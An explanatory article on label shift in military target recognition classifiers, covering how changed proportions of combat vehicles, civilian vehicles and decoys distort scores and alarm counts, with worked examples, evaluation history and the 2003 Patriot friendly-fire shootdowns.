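# Label shift in military target recognition: estimating and correcting for changed proportions of combat vehicles, civilian objects and decoys

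## How class proportions enter a target classifier's scores

Automatic target recognition uses computers to find and classify objects of military interest in data from radar, cameras and other sensors. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s. In most current systems, people make the final decision, according to Schachter's textbook *Automatic target recognition* (2020). The computer searches more data than an operator could and produces a list of what it found for the operator to review.

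Developers train a target classifier on labeled images of, for instance, combat vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys (dummies built to pass for combat vehicles). The class proportions in those images (the training mix) seldom match the proportions in use (the field mix). When only the proportions differ and each class looks as it did in training, statisticians call the change label shift. Label shift cannot be detected from any single image, but it makes the classifier's probabilities wrong, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

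### From sensor to score

In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace the classical target recognition design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. The design uses images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path, by day or night and in nearly any weather. A prescreening stage discards background that obviously contains no target and keeps candidate regions. A discrimination stage examines those regions more closely and removes natural clutter. The classifier then assigns each remaining object a category.

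The classifier in nearly all current systems is a neural network. Schachter describes its output as a list of numbers, one for each class, that can serve as probability estimates. For example, an object might score 0.90 for combat vehicle, 0.04 for civilian vehicle and 0.06 for decoy. The operator sometimes sees only the largest number and its label, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an earlier edition of the same textbook.

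The base rate of a class is its share of the objects that reach the classifier, which is different from its share of the vehicles in a district. Making the prescreener stricter changes the mix of objects it lets through, so the base rates can change even when nothing on the ground has changed.

The scores get their values from training. The usual procedure adjusts the network until its average cross-entropy over the training images is as small as possible. Cross-entropy is a penalty of −log s, where s is the score the network gave to the correct class. Take a group of training images so alike that the network must give them all the same score s for "combat vehicle", and let q be the fraction of the group that really shows combat vehicles. The average penalty for the group is

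−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s),

which is smallest at s = q. The best available score is therefore a head count, the share of combat vehicles among the training images that look like this one. Had the developers put in twice as many images of combat vehicles, a share of 0.90 would have become 0.95, and the network would have ended up with a higher score for the very same picture.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

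Bayes' rule separates what the image contributes to the score from what the mix contributes. Suppose for now that there are only two classes, combat and civilian vehicles, and let π be the base rate of combat vehicles. Write p(x | combat) for how often a combat vehicle produces an image like x, and p(x | civilian) for how often a civilian vehicle does. Among all observed objects, a share π × p(x | combat) are combat vehicles that look like x, and a share (1 − π) × p(x | civilian) are civilian vehicles that look like x. The probability that an object with image x is a combat vehicle, its posterior, is the combat share divided by the sum of the two. The civilian posterior has the same sum underneath, so dividing one posterior by the other cancels it:

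P(combat | x) / P(civilian | x) = p(x | combat) / p(x | civilian) × π / (1 − π)

Posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and odds of o convert back to a probability of o / (1 + o). The likelihood ratio contains all the evidence from the image, and the class proportions affect the posterior odds only through the prior odds.

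If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both classes gives an object a score of 0.90 for being a combat vehicle, the posterior odds are 9. The prior odds in training were 1, so the likelihood ratio is also 9. Where combat vehicles are 1% of objects, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1/12, about 8.3%.

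Counting gives the same answer. Suppose 9 in every 100 combat vehicles and 1 in every 100 civilian vehicles produce an image this suspicious. Among 10,000 objects, the 100 combat vehicles produce 9 such images and the 9,900 civilian vehicles produce 99. Combat vehicles therefore account for 9 of the 108 images, or 8.3%.

| Score learned at equal proportions | Likelihood ratio | Probability if combat vehicles are 10% of objects | Probability if they are 1% |
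|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 99% | 91% |

The last two rows matter when correcting scores a classifier has already produced. Neural networks often give overconfident estimates, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. If a network outputs 0.999 when the correct score is 0.99, the error is less than one percentage point at equal proportions, and few testers would notice it. At a base rate of 1%, the same error turns a correct probability of 50% into 91%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the general rule that an error keeps its size in log odds when class proportions change, but the resulting error in probability can grow or shrink.

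### Label shift and changes of appearance

Let y stand for the class of an object and x for its image. Label shift holds when, for every class y,

p_train(x | y) = p_field(x | y), while p_train(y) ≠ p_field(y).

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) uses this definition. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) calls the same thing prior shift and gives the example of a factory where a new maintenance policy makes faults rarer without changing what a fault looks like. The assumption is most plausible where the class causes the observation. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021), an outbreak changes how many people have a disease without changing the symptoms it causes. Vehicles fit the pattern because a tank's build largely determines its radar return.

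Adjusting the prior odds cannot correct for a change in appearance, because p(x | combat) in the field then differs from what it was in training and the likelihood ratio itself is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons. Much smaller changes can matter in radar images, where camouflage, a turned turret or a slightly different viewing angle can alter the pattern of a vehicle's echoes, according to Zhou and colleagues. Statistical tests can detect some of these cases, though in practice a move to a new region is likely to bring new traffic and new terrain together.

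Whether a change counts as a shift in proportions or in appearance also depends on how the classes are defined. "Civilian vehicle" covers small cars, buses and heavy trucks. If a field site has far more heavy trucks than the training set did, the average appearance of the civilian class changes even if each type looks the same as before, probably towards images that resemble military trucks.

### Confusion matrix, false positives and wrong alarms

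A confusion matrix shows how often a classifier gives each label to objects of each true class. The one below is for an invented classifier.

| True class | Labelled combat vehicle | Labelled civilian vehicle | Labelled decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat vehicle | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Civilian vehicle | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Decoy | 50% | 5% | 45% |

Each row covers one true class and adds up to 100%. As long as the way each class looks and the rule for choosing a label stay the same, the rows stay the same whatever the class proportions.

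The classifier raises an alarm when it labels an object a combat vehicle. The false positive rate is the share of objects other than combat vehicles that trigger an alarm. For civilian vehicles alone, this rate is 2% here, whatever the mix. The pooled rate for all non-combat objects depends on the mix because decoys trigger alarms much more often than civilian vehicles. The same classifier has a pooled rate of 26% in a training mix of one third each of combat vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys, but about 3.5% in a field mix of 2% combat vehicles, 95% civilian vehicles and 3% decoys.

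Test reports use the similar term "false alarm rate" with several meanings. Zhou and colleagues define it as false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives, which is the rate just described. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists versions per megapixel, per image frame, per square kilometre, per unit of time and per square degree of view. A rate per square kilometre rises with the number of civilian vehicles in the area, so a figure from an empty test range will not apply to a town. Such rates are also hard to verify. According to the chapter, confirming a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require identifying every object in an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

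The wrong-alarm share has a different denominator, the total number of alarms. A person looking at an alarm needs this number, and it depends heavily on base rates. Cassady (2019), in *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*, analyzes a radar detector that catches 80% of targets and raises a false alarm in 35% of cases where no target is present. If a target is present half the time, about 30% of the detector's alarms are wrong. The same calculation with a base rate of 1% gives 98%.

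In the 1950s the British researchers Woodward and Davies applied Bayes' rule, then often called inverse probability, to the reception of radar signals in noise. The receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, dates from the same decade. Psychologists, including Swets, applied detection theory to human perception. Radar practice, however, came to rely on thresholds that hold the false alarm rate constant, which can be set without a base rate. Cassady mentions one reason for the reluctance to use base rates, which is that critics have long objected to priors as guesses made before measuring. Cassady accepts a prior of 50% when nothing is known. That is a poor guess on a road full of civilian traffic, and a classifier trained on two equal classes has the same prior built into its scores.

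### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the objects it scores at 0.8 for a class belong to that class. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* defines a stricter version, complete calibration, in which the score equals the true posterior p(y | x) for every class. Because the posterior depends on the base rates, even a completely calibrated classifier is calibrated for a particular mix of classes.

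Suppose testers run a classifier on equal numbers of combat and civilian vehicles, and 900 of the 1,000 vehicles that score 0.90 are combat vehicles, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Then the share of combat vehicles drops from 50% to 1%, while the appearance of each class stays the same. Combat vehicles become 50 times rarer, so the 900 shrink to 18. Civilian vehicles become 1.98 times as common, so the 100 grow to 198. The classifier still gives all 216 vehicles a score of 0.90, but only 8.3% of them are combat vehicles. The same change makes every score except 0 and 1 wrong, because the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, and only the prior odds have changed.

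Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changed class proportions on 30 medical image tasks, from X-rays to microscopy. They compared a class-balanced test set with samples in which the largest class outnumbered the smallest by up to ten to one. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant, did not solve the problem. For networks without recalibration, accuracy on the balanced set differed from accuracy on the shifted samples by as much as 0.18. Few researchers in the field seem to check for these problems. Of 53 publications that used the same data, one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

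The experiment is good evidence that the arithmetic also works for real networks with imperfect scores. The researchers created the shifts by drawing different numbers from each class, so label shift held by design, and the result doesn't show how often it holds outside the laboratory. Their ratios were also milder than in the field mix above, where civilian vehicles outnumber combat vehicles by more than 47 to one.

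### Why training sets are balanced

Developers have a sound reason to avoid training on realistic proportions. In that field mix, a classifier that labelled everything "civilian vehicle" would be right 95% of the time but miss every combat vehicle. Kouw and Loog describe the equivalent in breast cancer screening, where always predicting "healthy" gives a low error rate but misses every patient with cancer. The usual remedies are to collect more examples of the rare class or give it more weight in training, and both change the class proportions reflected in the scores.

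Cost also leads developers to overrepresent military vehicles in the data they collect. *Definitions and Performance Measures* reports that data collection is often the main cost of developing a system, with expenses that include flight hours, hired test ranges, and rented foreign military vehicles and their drivers. A team that has rented a tank will therefore keep it on the range while the aircraft records it from all sides, rather than take one image of it for every fifty passing cars.

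Class proportions in public radar collections depend on how the images were collected. MSTAR, an American set from the 1990s, has 14,557 images, chiefly of ten types of military vehicle on grass, in fairly even numbers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in the field still use it. Their much larger successor has 194,324 images of 40 civilian vehicle types. They deliberately balanced the types, placed their own vehicles at set distances from one another, and left out dense crowds such as car parks. These choices are sensible for studying how a single vehicle reflects radar, but they make the collection useless as a record of traffic, which it was never meant to be. A developer who merged the two sets would get a training mix of about 7% military vehicles, a figure that reflects how many images each project collected rather than the traffic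 in any real place.

Many systems assume that the classes are equally common in the field. *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that probability estimates often rest on equal priors, such as 0.333 each for tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier, and that designers do not necessarily think such assumptions through. It asks testers to report the priors used in training and scoring along with their results.

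## Calculating how many alarms will fall on civilian objects

An evaluator who has a confusion matrix and an estimate of the field mix can predict how many alarms each class will cause. It takes one multiplication per class:

alarms from class j = N × p(j) × P(alarm | j)

Here N is the number of objects the classifier will see, p(j) is the share of them that belong to class j, and P(alarm | j) is how often the classifier labels an object of that class a combat vehicle. Summing the product N × p(j) × P(alarm | j) over all classes gives the total number of alarms, and dividing the civilian part by that total gives the civilian share. In *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, Petty (2025) uses the same product in work for the US Army to fill in a whole table of expected outcomes. P(alarm | j) comes from the confusion matrix measured in testing,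 but N and p(j) have to come from someone who knows where and when the system will operate.

### Counts per 10,000 objects

If 10,000 objects in the field include 200 combat vehicles (2%), 9,500 civilian vehicles (95%) and 300 decoys (3%), the invented classifier from the previous section raises 520 alarms. It raises an alarm for 90% of the combat vehicles (180 alarms), 2% of the civilian vehicles (190) and 50% of the decoys (150). Civilian vehicles cause 36.5% of the alarms, slightly more than combat vehicles do.

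In the training mix, where each class makes up one third of the objects, the same classifier raises about 4,733 alarms per 10,000 objects, and only 67 of them (1.4%) fall on civilian vehicles. The share of alarms that fall on civilian vehicles is 26 times as large in the field, although neither the classifier nor the appearance of any class has changed. The table shows the same calculation for other mixes. Its last column gives accuracy, the share of all objects labeled correctly.

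| Mix: combat / civilian / decoy | Alarms from combat vehicles | Alarms from civilian vehicles | Alarms from decoys | Civilian share of alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each (training) | 3,000 | 67 | 1,667 | 1.4% | 77% |
| 10% / 85% / 5% | 900 | 170 | 250 | 12.9% | 94% |
| 2% / 95% / 3% (field) | 180 | 190 | 150 | 36.5% | 95% |
| 2% / 98% / 0% | 180 | 196 | 0 | 52.1% | 97% |
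| 2% / 88% / 10% | 180 | 176 | 500 | 20.6% | 92% |
| 0.5% / 99% / 0.5% | 45 | 198 | 25 | 73.9% | 97% |
| 0.1% / 99.8% / 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 5 | 93.4% | 97% |

Below the first row, the number of alarms on civilian objects stays between 170 and 200, while the number on combat vehicles falls from 900 to 9. The civilian share of alarms rises mainly because there are fewer real combat vehicles to find.

Reporting only the civilian share of alarms can mislead, as the rows with no decoys and with 10% decoys show. Adding decoys cuts the share from 52% to 21%, but the number of alarms on civilian objects falls only from 196 to 176, and operators have more than twice as many alarms to examine.

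### Errors in the matrix and in the object count

Any error in the confusion matrix carries over into the counts, so the matrix needs validation first. Testers should have measured it on enough labelled objects that the developers did not use for training and that resemble those in the field. Dudgeon (1998), in the Lincoln Laboratory report *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, advises recording each entry as a ratio so that readers can see how much data it is based on.

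If a 2% false-alarm rate comes from 2 alarms among 100 civilian test vehicles, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24% to 7.04%. For 9,500 civilian vehicles, that means between 23 and 669 alarms, and the civilian share of all alarms could be anywhere from 6.5% to 67%. If the 2% comes from 200 alarms among 10,000 test vehicles, the range narrows to roughly 165 to 218 alarms.

The share of alarms that are real combat vehicles depends on how common each class is, so it cannot be calculated from the matrix alone. The column for the label "combat vehicle" contains 90%, 2% and 50%, which add up to 142%. Dividing 90 by 142 gives 63%, which is the correct share only where all three classes are equally common. In the field mix, the share is 35%. Dudgeon notes that there is no convention on whether rows or columns hold the true classes, which makes the matrix easier to misread.

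Like the base rates, N covers only objects that reach the classifier, so a traffic census can't supply it directly. A parked lorry that the sensor images on ten passes counts ten times. If that lorry resembles a missile launcher, it may well cause an alarm on every pass. The expected total stays the same, but the alarms will cluster, and actual totals will vary more widely around 190 than if the errors were independent.

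### What a 2% false positive rate amounts to

Whether 2% is a low false positive rate depends on how many civilian objects the classifier processes. At that rate, a test with 100 civilian vehicles on a range will produce two false alarms. A system that processes 9,500 civilian vehicles a day will produce 190 false alarms a day, or about 1,330 a week.

The calculation also works backwards, from a tolerable share of civilian alarms to the false positive rate a developer would have to achieve. Suppose a commander wants civilian vehicles to make up no more than 5% of alarms in the field mix. Combat vehicles and decoys together cause 330 alarms, so civilian vehicles may cause about 17. Their false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.18%. Raising the detection rate for combat vehicles from 90% to 100% would only lower the civilian share from 36.5% to 35.2%.

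Testers would need about 1,600 independent examples of civilian vehicles to be 95% confident that the classifier's false-alarm rate on them was below 0.18%, even if it raised no alarms in the test.

Many test reports give false alarms per unit of area or time instead of per object because, as Dudgeon explains, it is often hard to say how many separate chances for a false alarm a radar image contains. To use such a figure in the count calculation, an evaluator has to find out how many civilian objects were at the test site.

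### Accuracy and the detection curve

Accuracy rises from 77% in the training mix to 95% in the field mix, while the civilian share of alarms rises 26-fold. Accuracy is the average of the success rates for each class, weighted by how common the class is. The example classifier is best at recognizing civilian vehicles, so more civilian traffic raises its accuracy. Its 95.3% in the field mix is only 0.3 percentage points higher than the accuracy of labelling every object "civilian vehicle", which is 95.0%.

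A classifier that minimizes errors can miss an entire class even when that class is common. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) describes a disease that affects between 45% and 49% of people with any given combination of symptoms. Calling everyone healthy then gives the fewest possible errors but misses every sick person.

*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey that compares methods by their accuracy on the MSTAR images, notes that most studies leave out the collection's one decoy object and so have no true negatives. These studies test only whether a classifier can tell one target from another. Their accuracy figures may be close to 100%, but they don't provide the civilian or decoy rows that the count calculation needs.

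Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy and average precision have become the most common measures for detection. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so it does concern the alarms themselves, but it depends on the mix of objects in the test set. A test set with few civilian objects will overstate precision for areas where they are more common.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has a different weakness in that it does not show how many alarms will be wrong. That number depends on the mix of objects, but if civilian vehicles are the only other class, the detection rate and false positive rate do not. The example classifier has 90% detection and 2% false positives, near the ideal top left corner of the plot, whether combat vehicles are half of all objects or one in a thousand. Engineers value this stability because it lets them compare sensors and algorithms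 without guessing where they will be used.

With several classes of non-target, the curve can improve even when a larger share of alarms is wrong. From the training mix to the field mix, the pooled false positive rate falls from 26% to 3.5%, which moves the classifier's point on the plot left, towards the ideal corner, but the share of alarms that are wrong rises from 37% to 65%.

### Base rates in target recognition evaluation

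Researchers have long had the mathematics to account for base rates. Dudgeon's 1998 report writes out Bayes' rule with a prior for each target type, and recommends research into context, such as the fact that Scud missile launchers are often hidden near tree lines. But the standard performance measures it lists are the probability of detection, the false alarm rate and the confusion matrix, all of which a developer could report without stating a base rate.

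Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, began to object that such measures did not serve the systems' users. Bassham (2002), in *Automatic Target Recognition Classification System Evaluation Methodology*, argued that choosing a system on performance characteristics alone does not ensure that it works best in operations, and used a combat model to connect those characteristics to operational performance. Bassham, Bauer and Miller (2006), in *Automatic Target Recognition System Evaluation Using Decision Analysis Techniques*, developed an evaluation method that covers both the evaluator's and the warfighter's perspectives.

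Bauer then supervised the thesis that deals with base rates most directly, *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007). Kerns built a spreadsheet to compare five recognition algorithms on 3,893 test runs. It separates "horizontal" measures, the chance of each label given the true class, from "vertical" ones, the chance of each true class given the label. Kerns argued that programmers care about the horizontal measures, while a pilot looking at a symbol on a screen needs the vertical ones. Multiplying the confusion matrix by the base rates converts horizontal measures into vertical ones. An algorithm can therefore have good horizontal results but poor vertical ones when the targets it recognizes well are rare.

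Users of Kerns's spreadsheet enter the lowest, most likely and highest number of units of each type that they expect to meet, which Kerns thought would be easier to estimate than probabilities. The spreadsheet calculates the highest possible base rate for one type by combining that type's highest number with the lowest numbers for all the others. With 60 vehicles of one type and 10 each of the other four classes, the base rate is 60%. The spreadsheet then plots how reliable each label would be at the lowest, most likely and highest base rates, in what Kerns called Priors curves.

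Results for one of the four vehicle types, given the stand-in name "T-72", stayed good as long as that type was at least as common as expected. The reliability of the other three labels depended strongly on the mix of classes. When all five classes were equally common, those labels were correct about 65% to 80% of the time with one of the algorithms. By the odds rule, a label that is right 70% of the time when its class makes up 20% of objects would be right only about 16% of the time at a base rate of 2%, if the other classes kept their relative proportions. Kerns didn't test a mix like that; in the sample analysis, no class could fall below about 3% of the objects.

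The simplest algorithm always chose the class with the highest similarity score. It labelled objects that were not targets "Bradley", after the American armoured vehicle, 777 times, and "clutter", the correct answer, only 714 times. In a place where most objects are not targets, a "Bradley" label would be very weak evidence that an object is a Bradley.

Kerns considered adding the cost of each kind of mistake but left it out, because the costs were subjective and the populations only estimates. In 2009, Wagenman, Thorsen and colleagues included both costs and base rates in *Comparison of Classification Algorithms on MSTAR Data Using Risk-Based Empirical Statistics*. They multiplied the confusion matrix by both and summed the results to get an expected loss. They also criticized most attempts to extend ROC analysis to many classes for ignoring either base rates or costs.

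Because base rates in the physical world can be "extremely unpredictable", Wagenman and colleagues drew mixes at random from a distribution meant to represent expert opinion. They then chose the classifier setting for which the typical loss plus its spread was smallest. This is a sensible way to handle an unknown mix, but their trial on MSTAR is thin evidence. It used four random mixes, and one of the classifier's two input numbers came largely from a velocity entry in the image file's header, not from the picture.

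Petty's 2025 slides address the same problem for a safety score, which weights the right and wrong decisions in a test by their seriousness and combines them into one number. Petty points out that a score from a single test set, with its fixed proportions, doesn't show how the classifier would score at other proportions, and adds the expected proportions to the formula. The slides also present Drummond and Holte's cost curves, which plot a classifier's expected cost over the full range of proportions and costs.

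The full range of base rates matters because the better classifier can depend on the rate. Suppose classifier A detects 90% of combat vehicles with a false positive rate of 2%, classifier B detects 70% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and misses and false alarms count equally. If half of 10,000 objects are combat vehicles, A makes 600 errors and B makes 1,525. If only 2% are combat vehicles, A makes 216 errors and B makes 109. B makes fewer errors whenever the base rate is below about 7%, so a buyer who relied on a balanced test would choose A even if combat vehicles were rarer than that in the field.

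It is hard to tell from published work how far military programmes have adopted any of this. Petty still presents including the class mix as an extension of an existing method, 18 years after Kerns's thesis.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is the best-documented case of a weapon system designed for one mix of objects and used in another. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by flight profile and other characteristics. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The case differs from the vehicle example because the objects were aircraft and the victims were military aircrew.

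In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in cluttered airspace where misclassification is far more likely.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war in Iraq and found that its operating protocol was largely automatic, which would suit heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, the system faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (Dudney, 2003) gives the exact count as 41,404. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

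Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

The first shootdown came on 22 March 2003, as a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. They queried the aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and received no answer. The track met all the classification criteria, so they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

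FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it appeared to the crew to be working. The Patriot operators were newly trained and had engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. According to FlightGlobal, they were following up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) puts the time at under ten seconds.

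After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley's 2017 account describes how this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters, wanting to prepare for an engagement, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." The battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

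US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives the share against friendly aircraft as 18%. Measured against 41,000 sorties, two errors are about one in 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board considered each chance for a Patriot unit to observe a friendly aircraft. With 60 units in the field, it estimated that there were millions of such chances, and that even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown. On that basis, the error rate was around one in a million.

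If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all while making the same two errors, friendly aircraft would have been 0.2% of its engagements. A rate of failure that seems alarming in the war that took place would seem tolerable in the heavy attack that the designers had in mind.

The 18% is a rough estimate because it is based on only eleven engagements, which give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. Even that interval is valid only if the engagements were comparable, and the units had changed their procedures between the two shootdowns.

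This was not a pure case of label shift either. An aircraft's appearance changes when its IFF doesn't respond, because it gives a different signal from one whose IFF works. The false missile track did not come from any aircraft, and the frequency of such tracks depended on how the radars interfered with each other. The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that poor links between air defence units could leave a battery largely on its own.

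The British inquiry also blamed the classification criteria. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too wide and the rules of engagement not robust enough. The UK Ministry of Defence said that programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and that the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This comes close to a mistake about base rates, since the criteria covered weapons that Iraq was unlikely to have. Patriot units engaged nine missiles, none of which was an anti-radiation missile, and the only object they engaged as one was the Tornado.

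Training and testing also contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley writes that operational tests had revealed problems with track classification before the war, but that operator training did not reflect these warnings. He describes the training as largely rote drills that encouraged trust in the automation. The Army had assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes but had never tested whether they could. To predict the shootdowns, evaluators would therefore have needed error rates for the software and its crew together, measured under realistic traffic, not just a confusion matrix for the software. When the Army tested upgraded software after the war, with crews that Hawley considered poorly prepared, friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent.

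## Checking that the proportions have changed and the appearances have not

A predicted alarm count is reliable only if the field mix describes the objects the classifier will see and each class looks as it did in testing. The mix can largely be checked by asking how objects reach the classifier. Appearances are harder to check, and in some cases no amount of unlabelled data can show whether they have changed.

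### Which objects the base rate refers to

"2% combat vehicles" means little without the area, hours, sensor and stage of processing it refers to. Suppose a radar watches one road, and the classifier processes 9,000 vehicles by day, of which 45 are combat vehicles, and 1,000 at night, of which 155 are combat vehicles. Over the full 24 hours, combat vehicles make up 2% of the traffic. If there are no decoys, an alarm from the example classifier is right 48% of the time at that base rate, but only 18% of the time by day and 89% of the time at night. The pooled figure is therefore too high for the day shift and too low for the night shift.

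The population should therefore consist of the objects the decision will apply to, those that a particular sensor will pass to a particular operator in a given area and at given hours. Defining it more narrowly leaves fewer objects from which to estimate the proportions, so it can be narrowed only so far.

Tip-offs also change the proportions. If an intercepted radio call directs the radar to a particular wood, combat vehicles might make up 20% of the objects there, and an alarm would be right 92% of the time. As long as the call had nothing to do with how the vehicles look to the radar, only the proportions differ, and an analyst can correct for the change. The 20% applies only to objects found through tip-offs, so pooling them with objects found by routine surveillance gives a base rate that is wrong for both groups.

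A stricter prescreener also changes the mix, but it selects objects by their image, so the usual correction introduces an error. Suppose 100 combat vehicles and 900 civilian vehicles reach the classifier, and 90 of each give a strong echo. The classifier correctly gives objects with a strong echo a 50% probability of being combat vehicles. Engineers then raise the prescreener's threshold so that only strong echoes pass. Combat vehicles now make up half of the objects instead of a tenth, but the 50% probability is still right, because the objects with strong echoes are the same 90 combat and 90 civilian vehicles as before. An analyst who corrected for the new mix by changing the prior odds from 1:9 to 1:1 would wrongly report 90%.

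This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images changes but the probability of each class given the image does not. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for changed proportions can drastically worsen calibration when the actual change is covariate shift.

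In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Label shift keeps the likelihood ratio fixed, and covariate shift keeps the posterior odds fixed. If both stayed fixed, the prior odds would too. So when the proportions of two classes with overlapping images have changed, at most one of the assumptions can be true. Knowing how the objects were selected is often the best way to tell which.

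### When the mix inside a class changes

Suppose the example classifier raises an alarm for 1% of cars and 11% of tractors and trucks, all of which count as civilian vehicles. Cars made up 90% of the civilian vehicles in training, so the false positive rate for the class was

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

In a farming district at harvest time, only 30% of civilian vehicles might be cars. The rate is then

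0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%.

Among 10,000 objects in the example field mix, alarms on civilian vehicles rise from 190 to 760, and the civilian share of alarms rises from 36.5% to 70%, even though each car and truck looks the same as before.

Under label shift, the civilian row of the confusion matrix would have stayed the same, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proves. The rise from 2% to 8% therefore shows that label shift does not hold for civilian vehicles as a whole. It still holds for cars and trucks separately, so an evaluator can make the assumption hold by giving each type its own row in the matrix.

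Separate rows for cars and trucks also put bounds on the civilian false positive rate. In this example, the rate must lie between 1% and 11% whatever the mix, so 9,500 civilian vehicles would produce at most 1,045 false alarms. A buyer could ask for that figure before anyone has collected field data to estimate the mix.

This requires more testing. If the 11% comes from 22 alarms among 200 trucks, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 16%. Trucks also differ in load, cover and trailer, and an untested vehicle type has no row at all. The combat row needs the same treatment, because a force that has lost its tanks and fights from armed pickup trucks may trigger alarms at a rate far below the 90% measured in testing.

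### Tests on unlabelled data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same source. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many such tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, which they altered with noise, rotations and other changes. The best test overall used the classifier's scores. For each class, it measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores in the old and new data, then applies a stricter threshold because several classes are tested at once.

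The test detected strong noise in 87% of trials with 1,000 new images. It detected changed proportions less often. When the researchers removed between a tenth and all of the images of one class, the test detected the change in 7% of trials with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Failing to detect a change in a few hundred images is therefore weak evidence that the proportions have stayed the same.

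A positive result can be just as hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of the digit collection, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. They traced it to 6s written at a slightly different angle and judged it harmless to the classifier. The more basic problem in target recognition is that the mix has usually changed, so a sensitive test will be positive whether or not the appearances have changed too.

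Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, devised a test that allows for a changed mix. With two classes, it looks for a proportion p such that

p × (combat scores in training) + (1 − p) × (civilian scores in training)

matches the distribution of scores in the field as closely as possible. It then simulates data for which the assumption is true and checks how often they fit as badly as the real data. If they rarely do, no change of proportions alone can explain the field scores.

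The test needs full scores. With two classes and only the labels, some value of p will exactly reproduce any alarm rate between 2% and 90%, so a rate in that range cannot reveal a violation of the assumption. On artificial data, the test wrongly rejected the assumption about 5% of the time, as intended, and usually detected real violations. But it misses a violation that matters a great deal here. If civilian vehicles in the field get the same scores as combat vehicles did in training, the test passes because the field data fit perfectly with p = 1.

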